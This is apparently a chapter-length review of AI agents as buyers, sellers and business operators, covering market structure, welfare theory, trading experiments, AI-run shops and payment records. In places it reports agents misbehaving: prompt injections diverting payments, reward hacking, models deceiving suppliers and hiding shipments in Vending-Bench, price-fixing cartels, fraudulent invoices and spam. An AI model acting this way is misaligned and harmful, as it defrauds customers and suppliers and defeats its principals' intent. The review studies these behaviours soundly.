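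If most people use platform agents, the market could split into walled gardens, in which a few companies each offer a free assistant that deals only with sellers on that company's system. Each company can keep out fraudulent sellers and insure users against its agent's mistakes. It can also charge sellers for a higher place in the results, much as platforms sell advertising now. The company gains the most, because buyers and sellers can reach each other only through its system.

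The alternative is an open web of agents, in which any agent can deal with any other, just as any browser can open any website. Buyers and small sellers gain more here, since customers could find a restaurant without a booking platform and switch services very easily. Platforms could still earn money by settling disputes or insuring trips, but competition would reduce their fees. An open web also needs shared standards and a reliable way to find honest sellers. False ratings are cheap to post on ERC-8004, which shows that finding honest sellers is difficult. If one directory dominated, its owner could sell prominent placement, as the owner of a walled garden can.

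Shahidi and colleagues report that some platforms already block outside agents through lawsuits, technical rules and terms of service. The platforms complain that these agents use data that others paid to collect and keep accurate. Agent providers see the blocking as an attempt to shut out competition. Both can be right, in which case the useful question is what an outside agent should pay for access.

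Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. Guo and colleagues report that Amazon's Shop Direct now includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that Amazon's agent can buy tens of millions of them for customers. This gives customers more choice, but Amazon decides how its agent searches. Guo and colleagues also model a platform that earns commission only on the products it hosts. In their model, once AI can reach every seller, the platform generally does best by hosting the two better products and letting an agent choose for the shopper. Compared with the best arrangement without AI, this can help both the platform and its customers, help only one of them, or hurt both.

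Shoppers in a walled garden still own their money and receive the goods they buy, but they lose some power to direct their spending, because the platform decides which offers their agents can see. Agents that cost nothing to use may carry the same risk outside a walled garden. Shahidi and colleagues expect copies of agents to be so cheap that providers may give them away and earn money from advertising instead. A provider paid by sellers has a reason to make its agents favour them.

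### The first welfare theorem

Economists' main formal argument for relying on markets is the first welfare theorem. It states that, under certain conditions, nobody could rearrange the outcome of a competitive market to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient. The conditions are demanding:

- everything people care about has a price or an assigned owner
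- no buyer or seller is large enough to move prices
- people choose what they prefer, and always want at least a little more of something
- nobody affects anyone else except through trades at those prices.

To prove this, suppose a rearrangement made Maria better off and nobody worse off. Maria must have been unable to afford her new bundle of goods, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have bought it and used the leftover money to make themselves better off. The new bundles together would therefore cost more than the old ones. But at market prices, the old bundles already have the highest total value the economy's resources can produce, so the rearrangement is impossible.

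An outcome can be efficient in this sense even if one person owns nearly everything, because taking some of it away would make that person worse off. The second welfare theorem shows that, under further conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people start with and then letting them trade.

### What changes when an agent does the choosing

The proof depends on the claim that Maria would have bought the better bundle if she could have afforded it. This may be false if an agent shops for her, because the agent may misunderstand what she wants. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funding agency ARIA, says AI is "collapsing" transaction costs and describes agents as people's "faithful representatives". The theorem depends on both faithful representation and low transaction costs.

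Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for economies in which AI systems have some autonomy. Perrier compares the value each agent places on a bundle with what the bundle is worth to the agent's principal. If the two never differ by more than £5, the agent's choice leaves the principal at most £10 worse off than the best choice would, because the agent may overrate the bundle it buys by £5 and underrate the best one by £5. The market stays efficient if something, such as liability rules or audits, leads the agent to choose as its principal would.

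Perrier adds two cases in which people lose even though markets clear. A company may sell a cheap service while using AI to change what its customers want, an effect the price does not include. AI may also produce such convincing certificates that buyers can no longer tell authentic goods from fraudulent ones, so both sell at the same price. Perrier accepts that manipulation, fraud and agents who misjudge their clients' wishes are old problems, but argues that AI makes them common enough to undermine conclusions that economists used to draw safely.

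The new theorem offers limited reassurance, because its conditions hold only if someone has already solved these problems. It is more useful as a checklist of conditions to examine. Perrier notes that a failed condition removes the guarantee that a market is efficient, but does not prove that the market is wasteful.

Applying Perrier's theorem also requires deciding whose welfare counts. People's welfare always counts, but an AI system's counts only if someone has decided that it should before trading starts. Giving the system the power to spend money does not by itself make its welfare count.

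### When agents' mistakes move prices

The £10 limit is based on the assumption that prices stay the same. Hadfield and Koh consider the case where many agents misread their principals at once. The agents' mistakes can then change prices, which producers use to judge what people want.

Suppose a million people buy one loaf a day, half preferring white bread and half brown. If their agents buy the wrong loaf 10% of the time at random, 50,000 people who want white get brown and 50,000 who want brown get white, so bakers still sell 500,000 of each. Now suppose the agents all run on a model that is biased towards white bread, so that 10% of people who want brown get white, while everyone who wants white gets it. Bakers sell 550,000 white loaves and 450,000 brown. The price of white bread rises, bakers make more of it, and even someone who shops without an agent pays more for a white loaf.

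Hadfield and Koh give two conditions that together rule this out. Each consumer must be too small to affect prices, and agents' mistakes must be independent and average out to zero. The second condition is doubtful for AI agents because millions of people may use copies of the same model, which tend to make the same mistakes. A marketplace or advertiser that learns how to influence one copy can also influence the others.

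Consumers can sometimes benefit when their agents' choices differ from their own preferences. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh in which this gap lowers market prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the agents' mistakes. For example, an agent that refuses to pay a monopolist's price may lose its principal a purchase today but pressure the monopolist to charge less. Such gains depend on how developers design the agent, and random errors would not reliably produce them.

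Matching people with partners or employers raises a similar problem, even without prices. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population on people's behalf but represent them slightly inaccurately. When enough characteristics matter in this model, people get better matches by meeting just two others in person than by relying on the clones. Hadfield and Koh also discuss a more extreme failure, in which machines that copy themselves absorb all production and human consumption falls to zero, but that scenario belongs with models of growth.

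### How machine-speed trading can spread a crisis

Agents that react quickly and in the same way can also turn a small price fall into a large one. Suppose one trading program sells whenever a share falls by 2%. Its sale pushes the price down another 2%, which triggers a second program, whose sale triggers a third. Firms that lose money may sell other assets to raise cash, so the fall spreads to markets where nothing was wrong. Human traders can panic too, but they react more slowly, which may give people time to check whether there is any bad news.

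The 2010 flash crash is the standard example of how trading programs can do harm without being intelligent. According to Hadfield and Koh, the crash wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made it worse. Tomašev and colleagues go further, describing automated trading as the likely explanation for the crash.

A similar chain could begin in an ordinary goods market. Suppose a thousand manufacturers use copies of one purchasing agent, and a false report appears that a parts supplier is about to fail. Each agent reasonably cancels its orders. The supplier loses most of its income within minutes, its bank withdraws credit, and the supplier fails. No single cancellation would have caused this. A person who phoned the supplier might have discovered the mistake, but the agents share the same information and reasoning, so they provide no independent check.

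Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that could freeze an agent or a payment within moments and pass the hardest cases to people. This would address the speed of a crisis but do less about the similarity of the agents, especially if the overseers ran on the same model.

### Equal starting budgets

Tomašev and colleagues also propose markets designed for agents from the start. In one design, adapted from an idea of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, every user receives the same amount of an artificial currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing time or access to data. The aim is to pass Dworkin's "envy test", which requires that no user prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

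Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and the pool contains ten hours of fast computing and ten priority bookings. Ana wants mostly computing and Ben wants mostly bookings. If each hour and each booking costs 10 credits, Ana's agent buys all the computing and Ben's buys all the bookings, and neither person wants to swap.

The most serious objection, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, is that equal budgets do not make agents equally good at bidding. If Ben's agent rashly pays 20 credits for each of the first five bookings, it has nothing left. Ana's agent then faces no competition and can buy the other five bookings as well as the computing. Ben would now prefer Ana's purchases to his own, even though both started with 100 credits. Experiments have found that more capable agents negotiate better deals. A public body could give everyone the same bidding agent, but its supplier could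 then influence every bid.

The scheme also leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one, and it rewards anyone who can pose as several people. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human being, for example through an iris scan. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a companion to Perrier's paper with the same main title, describes a deeper problem. The second welfare theorem assumes that people's preferences do not change while they trade. Equal budgets may not have the intended effect if AI systems can duplicate themselves or persuade people to want different things.

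### Separate currencies for agents

Agents could also trade in their own currency, with limits on converting it into ordinary money. If an agent market crashed, the currency would lose value, but the limits would reduce the damage to wages and savings. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that using several currencies, each tied to a community or a purpose, could keep a failure in one market from spreading to the others.

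The currency still has to be exchangeable, because a hotel that accepts agent credits pays its staff in pounds. If the credits lose half their value overnight, the hotel takes a loss in pounds. Limits on conversion would slow the spread of a crisis, but they would also trap people who needed their money quickly. Free conversion would defeat the purpose of equal budgets, because a rich user could buy more credits. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect some regulation and human oversight at the point of exchange. Separate currencies thus reduce permeability but do not remove it.

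### Markets built around public goals

Tomašev and colleagues describe a "mission economy" in which agents earn currency for working towards a public goal, such as lower emissions. The idea comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's proposals for directing human economies. Tomašev and colleagues cautiously suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because a programmer can write the rewards and rules into the system and automatically check whether agents follow the rules.

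Payments in a market have to be based on something measurable, and agents may find ways to improve the measurement without advancing the goal. If a farming district pays agents for every litre of water they do not take from a river, some may pump groundwater instead. The district would then pay more even as its total water supply fell. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger, which AI researchers call reward hacking, and recommend designing the goals and rewards carefully. But a district can correct only the loopholes it notices, and capable agents will keep looking for new ones.

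Tomašev and colleagues concede that many human mission programmes have yet to produce results. They summarise a critique by Kirchherr and colleagues, who argue that governments tend to oversimplify the goal, impose it from above, consult too narrow a group and favour particular industries, and that success on one mission can set back another. Agents would not solve any of these problems, since people would still have to choose the goal and decide who bears the burden. The pilot schemes that Tomašev and colleagues recommend, such as running a campus energy grid, avoid some of the difficulty because everyone involved can agree on what to measure. A national mission to improve health or reduce poverty would have no such simple measure.

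## Experiments in which agents trade and run businesses

In theory, more capable agents negotiate better terms, and buyers benefit when searching is easy. Since 2025, AI companies and academics have tested whether this holds for today's models by giving agents money to spend, goods to sell and sometimes a real shop to run.

### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a classified-ads market for staff at its San Francisco office in which Claude agents did all the buying and selling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adding what the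 agent had earned and subtracting what it had spent. The agents posted offers and haggled on the messaging service Slack, and could not consult the people they represented.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants did not learn which one it was, or how the markets differed, until they had finished a survey. Agents in the real market struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The participants then met to hand over the goods.

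Because participants were assigned models at random, Anthropic could estimate how much difference the model itself made. To estimate the effect on prices, it compared sales of the same item across the four markets, using all 782 deals.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
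| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The average item sold for $20.05, so a seller with Opus gained about 13% of that price. In the most striking case, one seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

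The two price effects almost cancel, since these estimates imply that the price rises by only 23 cents if the buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus. A better agent's price gains therefore come mostly from the person on the other side, and everyone has a reason to pay for a better model even if nobody gets better prices once they all have one. The extra deals Opus users made could be a real gain, or they could be deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. There is no sign in the totals that weaker agents reduced trade overall, since the real market produced 186 deals and the other three, two of which included Haiku, averaged 199.

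Anthropic cautions that completed sales are not a random sample, so the price estimates overstate Opus agents' bargaining skill if those agents were better at finding keen buyers. Either way, everyone started with the same $100 and some people still did worse because of the model they were assigned, which is the weakness of equal-budget designs.

### Whether people notice a weaker agent

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank the bundles of goods they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

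Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this well, but the rankings support it less clearly. They split 17 to 11 in favor of Opus, and with so few people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant. Participants also had more information than usual, because the survey showed them the results from all four markets. In an ordinary market, the owner of the bike would have seen only the $38.

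Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did so received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and no longer significant. Instructions to bargain hard also did not significantly change the chance of a sale or the price that buyers paid. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. The race towards ever tougher agents that Hadfield and Koh describe may therefore depend more on which model people can afford than on what they tell it, at least when the instructions concern the agent's manner rather than a firm price limit.

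The agents sometimes misjudged what people wanted or said things that were false. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, talked as if it were moving into a new home. Even so, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that built the agents. They traded with colleagues, using their employer's money, in a market where nobody had much reason to cheat. One participant told the interviewer that he wanted his co-workers to think of him as nice, not as a haggler. Only 52 of the 69 participants completed the survey. The $2.68 figure applies to this office and these two models, but the finding that better models get better prices has some outside support, since Anthropic points to similar conclusions by Zhu, Sun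 and colleagues (2025) about how a model's size affects its negotiating ability.

### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace*, whose researchers were mostly at Microsoft, used invented customers and businesses, so it could calculate the best possible set of trades. Nobody in Project Deal knew what that would have been. The paper's larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent received a request, such as a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. It then searched the listings, questioned the businesses' agents, collected proposals and paid for one.

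The customer's gain from a purchase is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price, *V* is what a fully satisfactory order is worth to the customer, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $10 gives the customer a gain of $12. One that charges $8 but has no live music produces a loss of $8. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers.

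The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. With an ordinary search tool, the six commercial models did better than picking at random among businesses with the right menu or picking the cheapest without asking about amenities. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents could therefore hold a useful conversation and judge the answers, but they had more trouble with the search itself.

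Longer lists of search results led agents to make worse purchases. When the researchers raised the number of results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Standard search theory predicts the opposite, since a buyer can always ignore extra options. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. The researchers suspect that long lists led some agents to approach poorly suited businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them.

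### The first offer usually wins

Agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. The reported advantage of replying first was 10- to 30-fold, but it was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

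This habit can waste most of the benefit of easy search. In the earlier search example, an agent that could collect 99 quotes but took the first one would pay £50 on average instead of £1. Businesses would also learn that they win more orders by replying faster than by offering a better meal. A developer could weaken the bias with ordinary code that holds back proposals until several have arrived, though the experiment did not test this.

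The researchers also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed a Michelin listing or 50,000 satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The crudest attack was a prompt injection that instructed the agent to choose a particular restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most but was vulnerable to the strongest injection in the restaurant market. Injections against GPT-4o and two of the open models often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

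### Newer models as shoppers

By late 2026 these models were well behind the frontier, and newer experiments retest only parts of the result. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, and ran each task twice with the order of the options swapped. Five models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 took price and quality into account to varying degrees. *Magentic Marketplace* had also found that list order had little effect on its strongest models. These findings on list order don't apply to the bias towards fast replies, because the models saw all the options at once.

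In some newer tests, the order of the options still affects which one agents choose. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how large a price premium a marketing message can offset with an AI shopper. It found a strong bias towards the first option, and warns that any evaluation based on agents' choices has to control for this.

Kireyev's more important finding is that competent agents have different preferences. Kireyev estimated how strongly each model's choices responded to price and to guests' review scores. The ratio of the two gives how much a model will pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale. At a nightly rate of about $250, GPT-5.4 would pay $107, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini $222, and the smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, $500. Choosing from identical sets of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393.

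A traveller who asks for "a good hotel near Times Square" has not said how much an extra review point is worth, so the model supplies that value. The traveller still owns the money and gets the room, but the choice of model can determine how $146 a night is spent. Stating a budget gives the traveller back some control, but the model's own preferences, which may include brands, still affect the choice within that budget. After Kireyev controlled for location, 7 of the 23 models still preferred all five large hotel chains to a comparable independent hotel.

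Sellers' agents adapt to these buyers. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents in 20 simulated markets sold software tools to other agents and could rewrite their tools' descriptions each turn. The sellers ran on five models from different companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its descriptions in 77% of turns, the lowest rate, and Grok 4.6 in 100%, the highest. In 760 turns, Claude Opus 5 submitted 1,635 descriptions that exceeded the length limit. *Toolflation* calls this behaviour spontaneous, but the agents had no access to their usual tools, such as web search and files, so a seller had little to do except rewrite. The experiment is better evidence that agents will persistently use a way to influence buyers when given one than that they would look for one.

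### Vending machines in simulation

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in commercial roles, built a simulated vending business to test whether agents can stay solvent for months, a much longer task than shopping or haggling. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini turned a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. In those runs, an agent might misread a delivery date, forget an order, or start a long digression from which it rarely recovered.

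In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, an agent starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and must deal with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026, with an average final balance of $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates by calculation, rather than from a human player's score, that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

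Three newer models also competed with one another from machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives their average balances:

| Model | Alone | In competition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models did worse with rivals nearby, as economists would expect. The balances also reflect dishonesty. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. A real supplier would stop delivering or go to court, so the models might not be able to make or keep some of these profits outside the simulation.

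### Real shops and real money

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with a real machine in a trial called Project Vend. In the first phase, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, the model did poor business and had an identity crisis. A later trial in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom added a second agent as chief executive. Futurism reported that the business began with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the paper's reporters also talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. The AI chief executive did not prevent the purchases or the giveaway.

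Andon Labs then rented a shop in San Francisco. It gave $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. During the shop's first two weeks, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but had also muddled their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

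By September 2026 the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to Slashdot, citing SFGate. The shelves held paperbacks, board games and fancy soap dispensers, and the SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The reporter had to order a soft drink from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was standing at the counter. Sales fell far short of the cost of running the model, even before the cost of stock and premises.

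It is also unclear how far Luna runs the shop. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran it himself and an AI kept a checklist. In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It only recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). People at Andon Labs and the shop's clerks therefore help direct the business and share any credit or blame for its results.

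A café run by an AI agent in Stockholm made a better start. Andon Labs gave the agent, Mona, the lease, a budget and full operational authority, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong early sales. But the article covers only about two weeks, when curiosity may have brought in many of the customers, and high sales don't guarantee a profit.

Two other trials asked agents to find their own business idea. In one, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them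 a large number of emails. Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours. The agents spent about $360 on purchases and used about $2,800 worth of computing.

Andon Labs set stricter rules for a similar test that began on 30 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules required easy refunds. They also banned unsolicited messages, which ruled out the tactics that Qwen and Grok had used. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent so little on advertising. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page lists results for businesses including a service that prints funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost $503, and one called Santa Picked Up, which made four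 sales and lost $177.

The agents could build a website, open an account and take payments, but they lost money because they couldn't find enough people who wanted to buy. These losses don't prove that the businesses could never have made a profit, since few human founders make one in their first three days either.

### Price-fixing between agents

Andon Labs' competitive version of the vending test also lets the agents email each other, so they can try to fix prices. Andon Labs used it in July 2026 to test Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents wrote under pseudonyms and began to coordinate once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy street. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), all three paid $1.50 for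 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

Suppose three machines agree to charge $2.15 a bottle, and 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine or divide evenly if prices match. Each machine then sells 30 bottles at a margin of 65 cents and makes $19.50 a day. A machine that charges $2.14 instead sells all 90 at a margin of 64 cents and makes $57.60. If the others then cut their prices to $1.50, the cost of a bottle, no machine makes a profit from the next day on. Undercutting the agreed price is therefore more profitable only if the agreement would have lasted less than three days anyway, or if the others fail to retaliate.

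*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, which suggests that the agents kept making new ones. Over a simulated year, sellers that punish cheating should be able to keep prices high, but these agents apparently didn't punish it enough. Customers benefit when such agreements fail, so in this test the agents' dishonesty towards each other partly offset their willingness to overcharge customers.

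Some models collude more readily than others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors, and also earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. In September, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 played four games without colluding, but that is too few games and models to show that the problem has gone away. The lower earnings of Opus 4.8 suggest that owners who choose agents by profit could end up with ones that collude. However, the most profitable agents do not necessarily collude. GPT-6 Sol did not fix prices, and its average balance when running a machine alone was second only to GPT-6 Astra's.

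Agents may be able to keep prices high without emailing each other. If each one can see its rivals' prices and expects them to match any cut, it gains little by cutting, so prices can stay high without an agreement. *Magentic Marketplace* cites earlier experiments in which pairs of language models colluded, including those in a 2024 paper by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer on "algorithmic collusion". Collusion without messages would be harder to detect than the vending-machine cartels, which left a written record.

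### Trade among agents that need energy to keep running

In all these experiments, people told the agents to trade. Zhang and Shang's agents, which had to solve puzzles to earn the energy that kept them active, began to trade without being told to. The detailed results, from August 2026, show how much depended on the experiment's design.

Each agent began with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it ran its model. An agent that earned nothing would run out in under 13 days, about halfway through the experiment. The three puzzles available each day were worth 14, 22 and 34 units, enough in principle to support everyone. But the puzzles were hard, and in the 12 worlds in the main comparison, Zhang and Shang counted 62 solved puzzles, which earned 944 units. The agents had started with a total of 2,736 units, so they lived mostly on their initial supply, and on average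 each lasted about 11 of the 25 days.

Agents in those 12 worlds traded little. They made 86 transfers totalling 135 units, less than 4% of the energy they had to spend, and in two worlds they made none. In 34 cases the recipient could not have covered the next day's charge without the transfer, and in 30 of those the recipient kept running. Across all 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang confirmed 20 loans and 8 exchanges of votes for work. In one world, an agent promised another a share of the work in return for its vote, but gave the work to others after winning the election. It later admitted breaking the promise.

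Some of Zhang and Shang's comparisons do isolate causes. In half of the 12 main worlds, the winner of each election handed out the puzzles, while in the other half a computer assigned them at random. Work and energy were divided less equally when the winner had real power, mostly because agents' energy holdings diverged. The winners also gave themselves more of the work. However, there were fewer days when no one received an assignment, and the longest periods of exclusion were shorter.

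In four other worlds, agents could still see and transfer energy but no longer needed it to survive. They made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. Removing the instruction to survive barely changed how much agents helped each other. The transfers therefore depended more on what energy allowed an agent to do than on how the prompt described it.

The claim that trade requires productive work has weaker support. It is based on a single world without puzzles, in which agents made no transfers. Two of the 12 worlds with puzzles also had no transfers, so this result could easily be due to chance. Agents in the world without puzzles also had little reason to ask each other for help, because they received public supplies and still had energy left when a separate limit on model use stopped them.

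The researchers supplied the scarcity, the accounts, the transfer function and the elections, so the agents were choosing among actions that the rules already allowed. The models had also learned from human writing, which is full of loans, favours and political bargains. The six agents in each world started out identical, so they had little reason to specialise and exchange different products, as people in real economies do. The experiment provides better evidence about mutual aid and office-seeking under scarcity than about markets.

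### From small markets to real ones

Some experimenters say plainly that their simulated economies differ from real ones. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which studied groups of 12 to 20 agents, describes its systems as "not markets, not deployments". All its decisive runs used a single model, and no trader could enter or leave. *Magentic Marketplace* has a similar limit, because its businesses do not learn from one sale to the next. A real restaurant that lost every order to a faster rival would speed up its replies, and customers who kept getting bad meals would change assistants.

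Comparisons within an experiment usually carry over to other settings better than the specific amounts do. Project Deal gives good reason to think that a stronger model can get a better price when both sides haggle. Elsewhere, the advantage could be larger if sellers deliberately exploit weak agents, or close to zero in a supermarket where everyone pays the listed price.

Good results in a simulation are poor evidence of success in a real business. In Vending-Bench, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000 with a simulated vending machine, yet its successor could not sell anything in five real businesses. The two tests differ in length and in the kind of business. In addition, the designer of any simulated shop decides how many customers come and what they will pay, while a real shop has to attract customers. Vending-Bench therefore measures how well an agent manages existing demand.

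A failure in a small trial can be more informative. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters showed with one newsroom kiosk that customers could persuade an agent to give away its stock, which a simulation with a thousand honest customers would not have revealed. But a single failure doesn't show how often the problem would occur, and developers may fix it in the next model. None of these trials can show how much people are willing to let agents spend, because the experimenters provided the money.

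## What payment records show about agents' spending

In those trials, the experimenters supplied the money. For agents that spend their users' money, the x402 protocol provides the best public evidence, because every payment is permanently recorded on a public blockchain. There are hundreds of millions of these records, but several analysts who examined them found much less economic activity by agents than the total suggests. Supporters of the protocol cite the total as proof that agents already have an economy of their own.

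### What a blockchain entry contains

The entry for an x402 payment shows the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the time and the facilitator that submitted it. It does not show what the payer bought, whether the seller delivered it, or what kind of software signed the payment. A ten-line script that buys the same weather report every hour leaves the same kind of entry as an agent that compared twenty data sellers before choosing one. Load tests and payments to oneself also look the same, as Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs.

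Addresses also don't correspond one-to-one with people, since one company can own thousands of wallets and one wallet provider can hold money for thousands of customers. A payment record shows which key released the money, but not who owned the money, who decided to spend it, or who benefited.

Some people have a reason to inflate the number of payments. The explorer site x402scan ranks services by completed payments, and promoters of several crypto tokens cite payment counts. A seller can raise its rank by wash trading, which means paying itself or its associates to make activity look larger.

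### Finding x402 payments among other transfers

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to separate genuine purchases from other payments. It covers the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase developed and that carries most x402 payments.

Base does not label x402 payments, because the agent and the server exchange the payment request off the blockchain. It does record USDC transfers in which the sender signs an authorisation and another party submits it. There were 140.3 million such transfers in the period, worth $772.1 million, but shops, trading venues and bridges between blockchains also use this method. Ling and colleagues therefore kept only the transfers submitted by a known x402 facilitator. To identify facilitators, they combined two independently compiled lists,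 which agreed on 29 of 30. This left 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million, so the filter removed under 3% of the transfers but 94% of their total value.

A looser rule produces implausibly large totals. Adding up all the USDC sent, for any purpose, by every address that had ever submitted a signed transfer would give $42.3 billion.

The blockchain records the facilitator as the sender because it submits the transfer and pays the network fee, so counting senders would find only the facilitators' 129 addresses. To find the true payers, Ling and colleagues read the signer of each authorisation and checked that the money had left that signer's wallet. They found 491,587 payers and 116,781 recipients.

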